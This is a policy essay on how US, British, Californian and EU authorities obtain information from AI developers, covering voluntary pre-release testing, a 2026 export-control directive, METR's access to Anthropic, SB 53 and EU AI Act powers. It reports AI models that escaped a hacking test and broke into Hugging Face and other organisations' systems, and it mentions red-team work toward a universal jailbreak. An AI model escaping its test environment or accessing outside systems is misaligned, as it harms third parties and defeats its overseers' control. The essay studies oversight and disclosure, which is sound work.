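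AI supervisors might do better than bank supervisors because they would have only a few companies to watch, and their most important questions would be narrower than whether an entire bank is sound. They could also rerun a test on a model, which bank supervisors cannot do with a bank's next ten years of lending. But bank supervisors have had more than 150 years of practice, and recent budgets suggest that even established supervision is easy to weaken. The Federal Reserve announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by about 30%.

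Tarullo thinks AI may be the best hope for improving bank supervision, because it could help examiners find problems in large volumes of records. A supervisor of AI developers could use AI the same way, but might have to buy the system from a company it examines.

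## What AI developers have told governments in the United States and Britain

Officials in the United States and Britain see unreleased AI models mainly because developers agree to show them. Neither country supervises AI developers the way it supervises banks. Developers show the models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, or to Britain's AI Security Institute. Both bodies test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but can't fine a developer for what they find.

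### What the government testers receive

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

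Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. NIST did not break down the 40 evaluations by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether the five companies were equally open.

A government that has access to the model depends less on the developer's candour. An inspector who thought to try long conversations with the chatbot could hold a hundred of them and discover the faulty address filter without seeing the engineer's memo. But like any outside test, this would not reveal which safeguards the company had rejected or what other models it had.

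These evaluations are exploratory inspections that a company can refuse. NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. Its announcement mentions no restriction on how the results may be used, so a company that hands over a model lacking safeguards has no public assurance about what other parts of the government may do with those results.

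Britain's institute also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden consider its role more institutionalised than that of the American testers (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The institute sometimes makes its findings public. On 9 June 2026 Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on X that the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for a very broad range of requests.

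Three days later Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but they give different impressions of how well the safeguards were working. If testers can publish their own findings, the public can check the developer's account against them.

### The order of 2 June

President Biden ordered companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, but President Trump cancelled that requirement. But by May 2026, new models had become so good at finding software flaws that the White House was considering its own review. People at leading companies said they were cooperating, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

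The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process with three steps:

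1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners", which it selects together with the government, before releasing it more widely.

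The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, but Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### The export-control directive

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

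The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which identified a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. SiliconANGLE cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Commerce Department had acted on a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and builds its own models. Axios later reported the same.

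Anthropic had reason to play down the weakness, and the government published no evidence that it was serious, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The government also did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often used that power to control chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February.

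Anthropic's complaint about procedure is stronger than its complaint about the evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. It had also been fairly open before the launch. By its own account, the US government, the British institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, and it had said publicly that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. This openness did not protect it when the Commerce Department received one specific example.

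One person familiar with the matter said an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have prevented the export controls, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Without such a scale, a developer cannot know whether reporting a weakness will lead to a technical discussion or a ban.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Later in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had made clear this was not its preferred long-term arrangement. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved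 the model.

In July, after negotiations, OpenAI announced a wide release. Altman called the process very productive. Axios reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had both received "nods" from the government before wide release, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. This arrangement let the government influence the release without taking responsibility for it.

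The June order set a deadline of 1 August for the framework. On 3 August, an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

### Whether the process is voluntary

OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market within hours. Calling its decision "voluntary" is legally accurate but a poor description of the choice it faced, much as it was when DeepSeek withdrew its app in South Korea.

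Companies had reasons to cooperate besides the threat. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and the White House had already previewed the model's abilities. A source told Axios that officials intervened because of what GPT-5.6 could do, not because they had become stricter. The leading companies also wanted to get defensive tools to cybersecurity teams quickly, which is easier with the government's help.

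A formal demand might have suited OpenAI better than an informal request. The FTC's order to chatbot companies listed questions and set a deadline. The request to OpenAI had no published standard for passing, and Altman could only hope for a wider release a couple of weeks later. American insurers preferred compulsory examinations to looser inquiries because the examinations offered more confidentiality, and an AI developer might prefer compulsion because it is more predictable.

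The US process also lacked the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The government could make a request or use export controls to shut down a product. The early OCC had similarly few options with banks. A published scale of responses could have started with a deadline for fixing the weakness.

### Whether acting on a report discourages the next one

Amazon reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5, so the directive did not punish Anthropic for its own disclosure. The directive may encourage companies to report their competitors, since a single report led to a company's best models being taken off the market. Such reports would make it harder for developers to conceal problems, but a competitor has a reason to exaggerate, and the government would need its own testers to check the claims.

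A developer that finds a weakness in its own released model has less reason to report it. Suppose a ban would cost it £50 million, it has broken no rule, and it sees a 40% chance that someone else will report the weakness. Reporting costs £50 million if the government responds with a ban, while silence costs £20 million on average. If the company concludes from the Amazon episode that the chance is 80%, silence costs £40 million and is still cheaper. Only a penalty for concealment can reverse this. The penalty would have to be at least £75 million if the chance of detection is 40%, or £12.5 million if it is 80%.

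Before release, the same threat encourages companies to report weaknesses. Suppose that reporting the weakness then would only delay the launch and cost the company £5 million, while a ban after launch would cost it £50 million. The company is financially better off reporting if it sees more than a one-in-ten chance that somebody will find the weakness later and cause the ban. A government that wants early reports therefore has to respond much more mildly before launch than afterwards. The short delay to GPT-5.6 fits that pattern, though the government never promised to follow it.

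The directive could also make developers more cautious about giving access to outside testers. The British institute could promise never to use a finding against a developer, but that promise would not bind the US Commerce Department, which can read the institute's public posts. SiliconANGLE found it unclear whether the institute's work had contributed to the directive. A developer might still ask for more control over publication next time, which would weaken independent testing as a public check.

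Nobody has published a count of developers' confidential reports before and after June, so these predictions remain untested. But officials seem to have recognised the problem by November, when the president's AI task force advised agencies to limit liability so that companies would report more.

### The Joint Commitment on audits

Over the summer, several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, use independent auditors and have a board-level committee review reports on their internal controls. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally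 binding' safety commitments*.

Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the FTC. News of the FTC's investigation into AI companies appeared on the same day as Duball's article. A company deciding how frank to be with its new auditor therefore had to consider that the FTC might later demand the auditor's findings.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considered the agreement a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered. The signatories have begun to bring in outsiders, but they still choose whom to admit and what to show them, a weakness familiar from the audits in Gujarat.

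On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI said the agreements met its White House commitment, which may also be right because that commitment was weaker than Altman's pledge.

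### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had the most revealing access of this kind. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, but that evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

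METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

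The table compares the recent pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

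METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders would have struggled to reach that conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument untenable.

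Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what might slow the research down. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers have to trust its judgement on the most important points.

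A reader with access to the private version of a risk report can see what the public version leaves out, as with Anthropic's report from August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. It also considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

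The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that outside scrutiny helped.

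Earlier in the year, METR had found a smaller mistake through its access to unpublished material. When Anthropic argued that its February models posed very little risk, it counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence inadequate. A reader with only the company's summary could not easily have spotted the error.

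Even this access depended on the company's goodwill. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on it, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result, but a regulator with compulsory powers could have required an answer. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

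The subject of an inspection may affect how much a company redacts. In a pilot early in 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The companies may find it easier to publish evidence about misbehaving agents than evidence that would help a competitor build better ones.

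A government might be able to read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company. The subpoena would be a compulsory exploratory inspection, and Congress could keep commercial secrets confidential, as bank examiners do. It would weaken later evaluations if companies showed evaluators less because they expected Congress to demand the same evidence.

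### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires some disclosures. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with New York's similar RAISE Act. The table shows the main duties of large developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
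|---|---|---|
| What must the developer publish? | A safety framework, with a yearly review, and a report before each new frontier model's release | The same |
| What must it report in confidence? | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | The same |
| How soon must it report a critical safety incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
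| Must it register? | No | Yes, every two years |
| Does the Act protect employees who raise concerns? | Yes, if their job involves the risk of critical incidents | No |

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for missing reports and for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That maximum is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, but SB 53 does not create a permit that California could suspend.

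*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois in its first year. The report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. Basic questions of implementation remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also calls for California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

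Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet compare the incidents companies reported with those that came to light in other ways. Two of the Carnegie report's authors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, one to Anthropic and the other to the state office that receives the incident reports. Their experience is useful, but their interest in the law is a reason to want the figures themselves.

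The "verify" part of the scheme looks weaker than the "trust" part. Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism in the law for checking what companies submit. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments without the underlying test data, so officials cannot tell whether a summary leaves out an awkward result. METR found the miscounted survey answer because it could compare the company's summary with other material, and California has no routine way to make such comparisons.

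Private lawsuits may provide some verification. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over one of the summer's break-ins, in which the plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that an AI system's autonomy is no defence. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that a summary left out, and can make other companies' lawyers more careful about what goes into their summaries.

SB 53 also covers only what it defines as catastrophic risks. Leaking home addresses is not one of them, so the company with the faulty address filter would have nothing to report under it.

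### Models that regulators do not know exist

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it, but none of this happens with a model that only the company's own staff use. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators therefore cannot reliably find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how companies use them. These models often have fewer safeguards than released ones and more freedom, such as access to the company's code or permission to start training another model.

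A power to demand information does not solve this problem on its own. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself. But officials would first have to know that the bill covered the developer, which depends on facts about its models that only the developer might have. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because officials need the information before they can use the power to obtain it. The bill would also ban releasing a model without complying, but that would not affect a company that never released its model.

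The June executive order has a similar gap, because its 30-day review happens only before a release. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but only those that developers chose to submit. New York's register will list the companies that build frontier models, but not the models themselves. Both state laws require developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company could gradually expand a model's use without ever deciding that it had become extensive.

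Quarterly reports can also miss rapid changes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at plants, where they can watch monitoring data as it arrives.

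The circularity is less serious for the leading developers than for unknown ones. Officials already know that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build advanced models, so they lack only a list of the internal ones. A law could require each company to report regularly any model its staff use that outperforms its best released model, and penalize omissions. The company would then have to lie to conceal a model, and in Friesen and Gangadharan's experiment people were more reluctant to lie than to stay silent. Officials could check the list against records of computing power and what employees told them. A small developer that had never released anything would still escape notice unless it registered or someone reported it.

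## The European Union: from cooperation to formal powers over AI models

The European Union recently gained the power to demand information from AI developers instead of only asking for it, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In August 2025, duties under its AI Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which could affect the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, which oversees the models through its AI Office, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

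### A year of duties without penalties

Until that date the AI Office could contact developers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach as very cooperative. Mätzler's company represents model developers in the EU, so it dealt with the Office directly.

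The cooperative approach produced little information about training data. Many developers published only a sketchy summary or none at all, and some did not answer informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers probably feared the Commission, which could not yet fine anyone, less than they feared authors and publishers, who could use a detailed summary to sue them.

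Access to models also depended on what each developer was willing to give. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations. The Decoder reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its cybersecurity models, while Anthropic had not granted access to Mythos. Anthropic had some reason to hesitate, because each new user of such a model gives thieves another way to reach it. OpenAI stood to gain from looking more open than its rival, so its offer is weak evidence of how frank it would be about its own faults.

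The US directive of 12 June complicated the dispute between Anthropic and the Commission by barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, a later model. For a time, Anthropic could not have shown the model to most Commission officials without violating the directive. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models on the EU market instead of waiting for developers to offer it. A developer might still argue that a model it supplies to only a few partners is not on that market, and a US order could conflict with an EU one.

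### The powers since 2 August 2026

The main powers are in four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A fine for failing to answer, or for an incomplete or misleading answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts | A fine for refusing access |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, or make a developer's own commitments binding | A fine, or a reopened case if the developer breaks its commitments |
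| 101 | Impose fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives two limits on fines, 3% of turnover and €15 million. The 3% limit is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the leading developers.

The fines for poor answers matter most for candour. In the earlier calculation, a company that had broken no rule would report a fault with costly implications only if it risked a penalty of at least £20 million for hiding it. A developer with a turnover of £1 billion now risks a fine of up to £30 million for giving the Commission a misleading answer. But the fine helps only if the Commission has asked a question that covers the fault, or if the fault has caused an incident that the developer must report.

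The evaluation power in Article 92 of the EU AI Act can be used for either learning or enforcement. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, but only if the answers to its earlier demands for information were insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect a breach, and the developer could not refuse this exploratory inspection. A request for access must state its purpose, so the developer should know which kind of inspection to expect. But the article does not stop the Commission from using what it learns in an exploratory evaluation to punish the developer later.

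Before requesting access, the AI Office can invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about its internal tests and safeguards. This sounds like the hypothetical inspector's friendly visit, and a developer might reasonably expect it to be as informal.

### How much access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. It lets the European Commission demand whatever access suits the aim of an evaluation, including access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers it runs on. This access can match what the developer's own employees have. Anthropic gave METR similar access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

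The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fix only those. But as with CAISI's tests, evaluators would not learn which safeguards the developer had rejected just by having access to the model.

The Commission chooses any outside experts it uses. It has to consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share with it. The developer can object to an expert but cannot pick a more lenient one, which avoids the main weakness of the old audits in Gujarat. But an expert who hopes to work for the developer later may still be lenient, and few people have both the skills to evaluate a leading model and no history of working for the industry.

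### One procedure for learning and punishing

NASA's reporting scheme and the British health investigators keep what people tell them from those who impose penalties, but the EU regulation has no such separation. Under Article 5, the Commission may use its powers to demand information, evaluate models and require changes before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. A developer answering questions at that stage may not know whether the Commission will use its answers to learn or to build a case.

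Even an invitation to a structured dialogue can give the Commission more time to impose a fine. It normally has five years from a breach, or from the end of the breach if it continued. Under Article 10, anything the Commission does to investigate the breach restarts the five years, and the regulation lists an invitation to a dialogue as an example. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026, the time limit would expire on 1 September 2031. But if the Commission invited the developer to talk about the breach on 1 March 2029, it could impose a fine until 1 March 2034. Further steps could extend the limit to ten years after the breach, or longer if the case went to court.

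The invitation restarts the clock whether or not the developer accepts, so a developer that sees this as a trap could not avoid it by refusing to talk. The greater risk is that the developer might mention, in an open conversation, a breach the Commission had not known about.

Under Article 9, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for proceedings it has opened agrees that the accused company may get access to them. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a filter meant to stop its model from helping hackers, and sends its test results to the Commission to help with a case against a rival whose filter has the same fault. If the Commission relies on the results in its preliminary findings, the rival can see the results with the business secrets blacked out. The rival's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the complete version but may not pass it on.

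The rule is fair because the accused company needs to see the evidence to defend itself, but it gives the first developer a reason not to volunteer documents. Documents that the Commission compels a company to supply can reach the accused in the same way, but a developer that volunteers documents may expose results that nobody would have thought to demand. The regulation has no separate rule for documents a developer volunteered before proceedings began, and it does not exclude them from a later case.

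The regulation lets the Commission reopen a case it closed without a fine if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that wants the matter settled for good therefore has a reason to disclose everything relevant. But unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, the regulation does not set a discount for firms that report themselves.

The lack of separation between learning and enforcement does not necessarily stop developers from talking openly, since banks also talk to supervisors who can punish them. But American banks have had decades to learn how their supervisors treat honest admissions, which rivals' lawyers normally cannot read. By December 2026, the AI Office had used its formal powers for only a few months, so developers had little experience of how it would treat them.

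The EU also has some of the middle steps that the US government lacked in June. The Commission can ask, demand, evaluate, require a correction and accept a binding commitment before it imposes a fine. It can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A developer that reports a weakness can therefore reasonably hope for a milder response than a ban.

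### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal demands, under the heading "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know about safety:

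- How developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model.
- How much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- How they monitor the use of a model after its release.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the security questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The question about outside recommendations may reveal more unflattering facts, because a developer that ignored an evaluator's advice has to say so or risk giving an incomplete answer. The FTC's order similarly made companies list the safeguards they had rejected.

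The Commission also sent copyright questions to more than 30 AI companies. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions. She said the Commission did not send the safety questions to some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

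Developers therefore had a modest incentive to talk early, since answering informally might spare them a formal demand. This resembles the lower steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but developers cannot count on it. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered information about their incidents that summer.

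### The summer incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems. A week after OpenAI's announcement, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) listed four more platforms that the models had breached.

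At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. By then Anthropic had found and disclosed a fourth case.

OpenAI told the Commission about its part in the Hugging Face attack before disclosing it in a blog post. A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also reports that OpenAI told the AI Office. Hugging Face had announced the attack itself on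 16 July, before OpenAI admitted to it, so the official must have been referring to OpenAI's role. Commission staff who read Hugging Face's announcement would have known about the attack but not who was behind it.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September.

| Incident | What the agents did | What the company told the AI Office |
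|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Broke into the platform's systems | Reported it |
| Three outside organisations (Anthropic) | Gained unauthorised access | Informed it before going public |
| RubyGems, a software registry (OpenAI) | Tried to exploit a security flaw in May, according to independent researchers | Made no formal report |
| A German-language website (OpenAI) | Used it as a makeshift discussion forum | Did not report it |

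OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. The AI Office knew about the incident by mid-September and was in contact with the company. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting the duty narrowly, since it had reported only what seemed to be its worst case.

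The risk of discovery would also explain the pattern. By the time OpenAI announced its role, Hugging Face had been investigating the attack in public for days and might well have traced it to OpenAI. Few people outside OpenAI seem to have known about the RubyGems incident until researchers published their account in September. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this behaviour. But the pattern does not fit the theory of trivial confessions, since OpenAI reported what seemed to be its most serious incident.

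A notice can also leave out a lot. In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed report on the attack, while OpenAI published seven bullet points, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. Security experts found that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Without seeing the July notice, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI told the AI Office about this.

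The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging some of the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Bot Mutiny. The documents may have been evasive, or honest but written before the AI Office knew what to ask. The ICO also needed a formal demand to get Snap's risk assessments, but it later published what Snap had handed over at each stage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies remain confidential.

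The requests about the incidents may have been a second set. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates them to October and says the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

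If the investigations open, the two companies will have gone from private notices to possible fines in about five months. Another developer's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to say less. But OpenAI could hardly have kept its part in the Hugging Face attack secret for long, and trying to would have given the Commission more reason to investigate.

### Whether the Act covers tests

Both companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack, since Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's definitions support this reading. Huxiu notes that they exclude models a developer uses only for research, development or prototypes before release, and that a company becomes a "provider" with duties only when it places a model on the EU market.

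The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, describes one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a released product available in Europe, not just a prototype, and says its developer has to keep it secure and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch also conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack, but warn that the duty may not cover future incidents. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

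The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol seems strong, but it depends on when the model entered the EU market. OpenAI limited it to approved partners in June and released it widely in July, the month of the attack. If the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, OpenAI's duties for it should still apply even though the company was also running a test. The argument does not work for the unreleased model, so if only that model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a good case that the Act did not apply, although the damage to Hugging Face could have been the same.

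A narrow reading would leave the AI Office poorly informed about the most capable models, since developers usually test them internally for months before release. It would also worsen the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because a developer asked about an internal model could answer that the law did not cover it. Illinois's new AI law names development as well as deployment, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in American state laws still depend on deployment.

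The incidents happened before 2 August. At the time, developers had duties but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it cannot punish them for conduct in that period. The Commission could more easily punish a false answer to its requests, because the companies replied after its powers took effect.

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the law may not have required OpenAI's July notice. If it did not, the notice reflects better on OpenAI. A company unsure whether it has to report can use the doubt to justify staying silent, or it can report to be safe, as OpenAI did. If a court later decides that the exemption covers tests, developers will have less reason to report as a precaution.

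### Comparing the two periods

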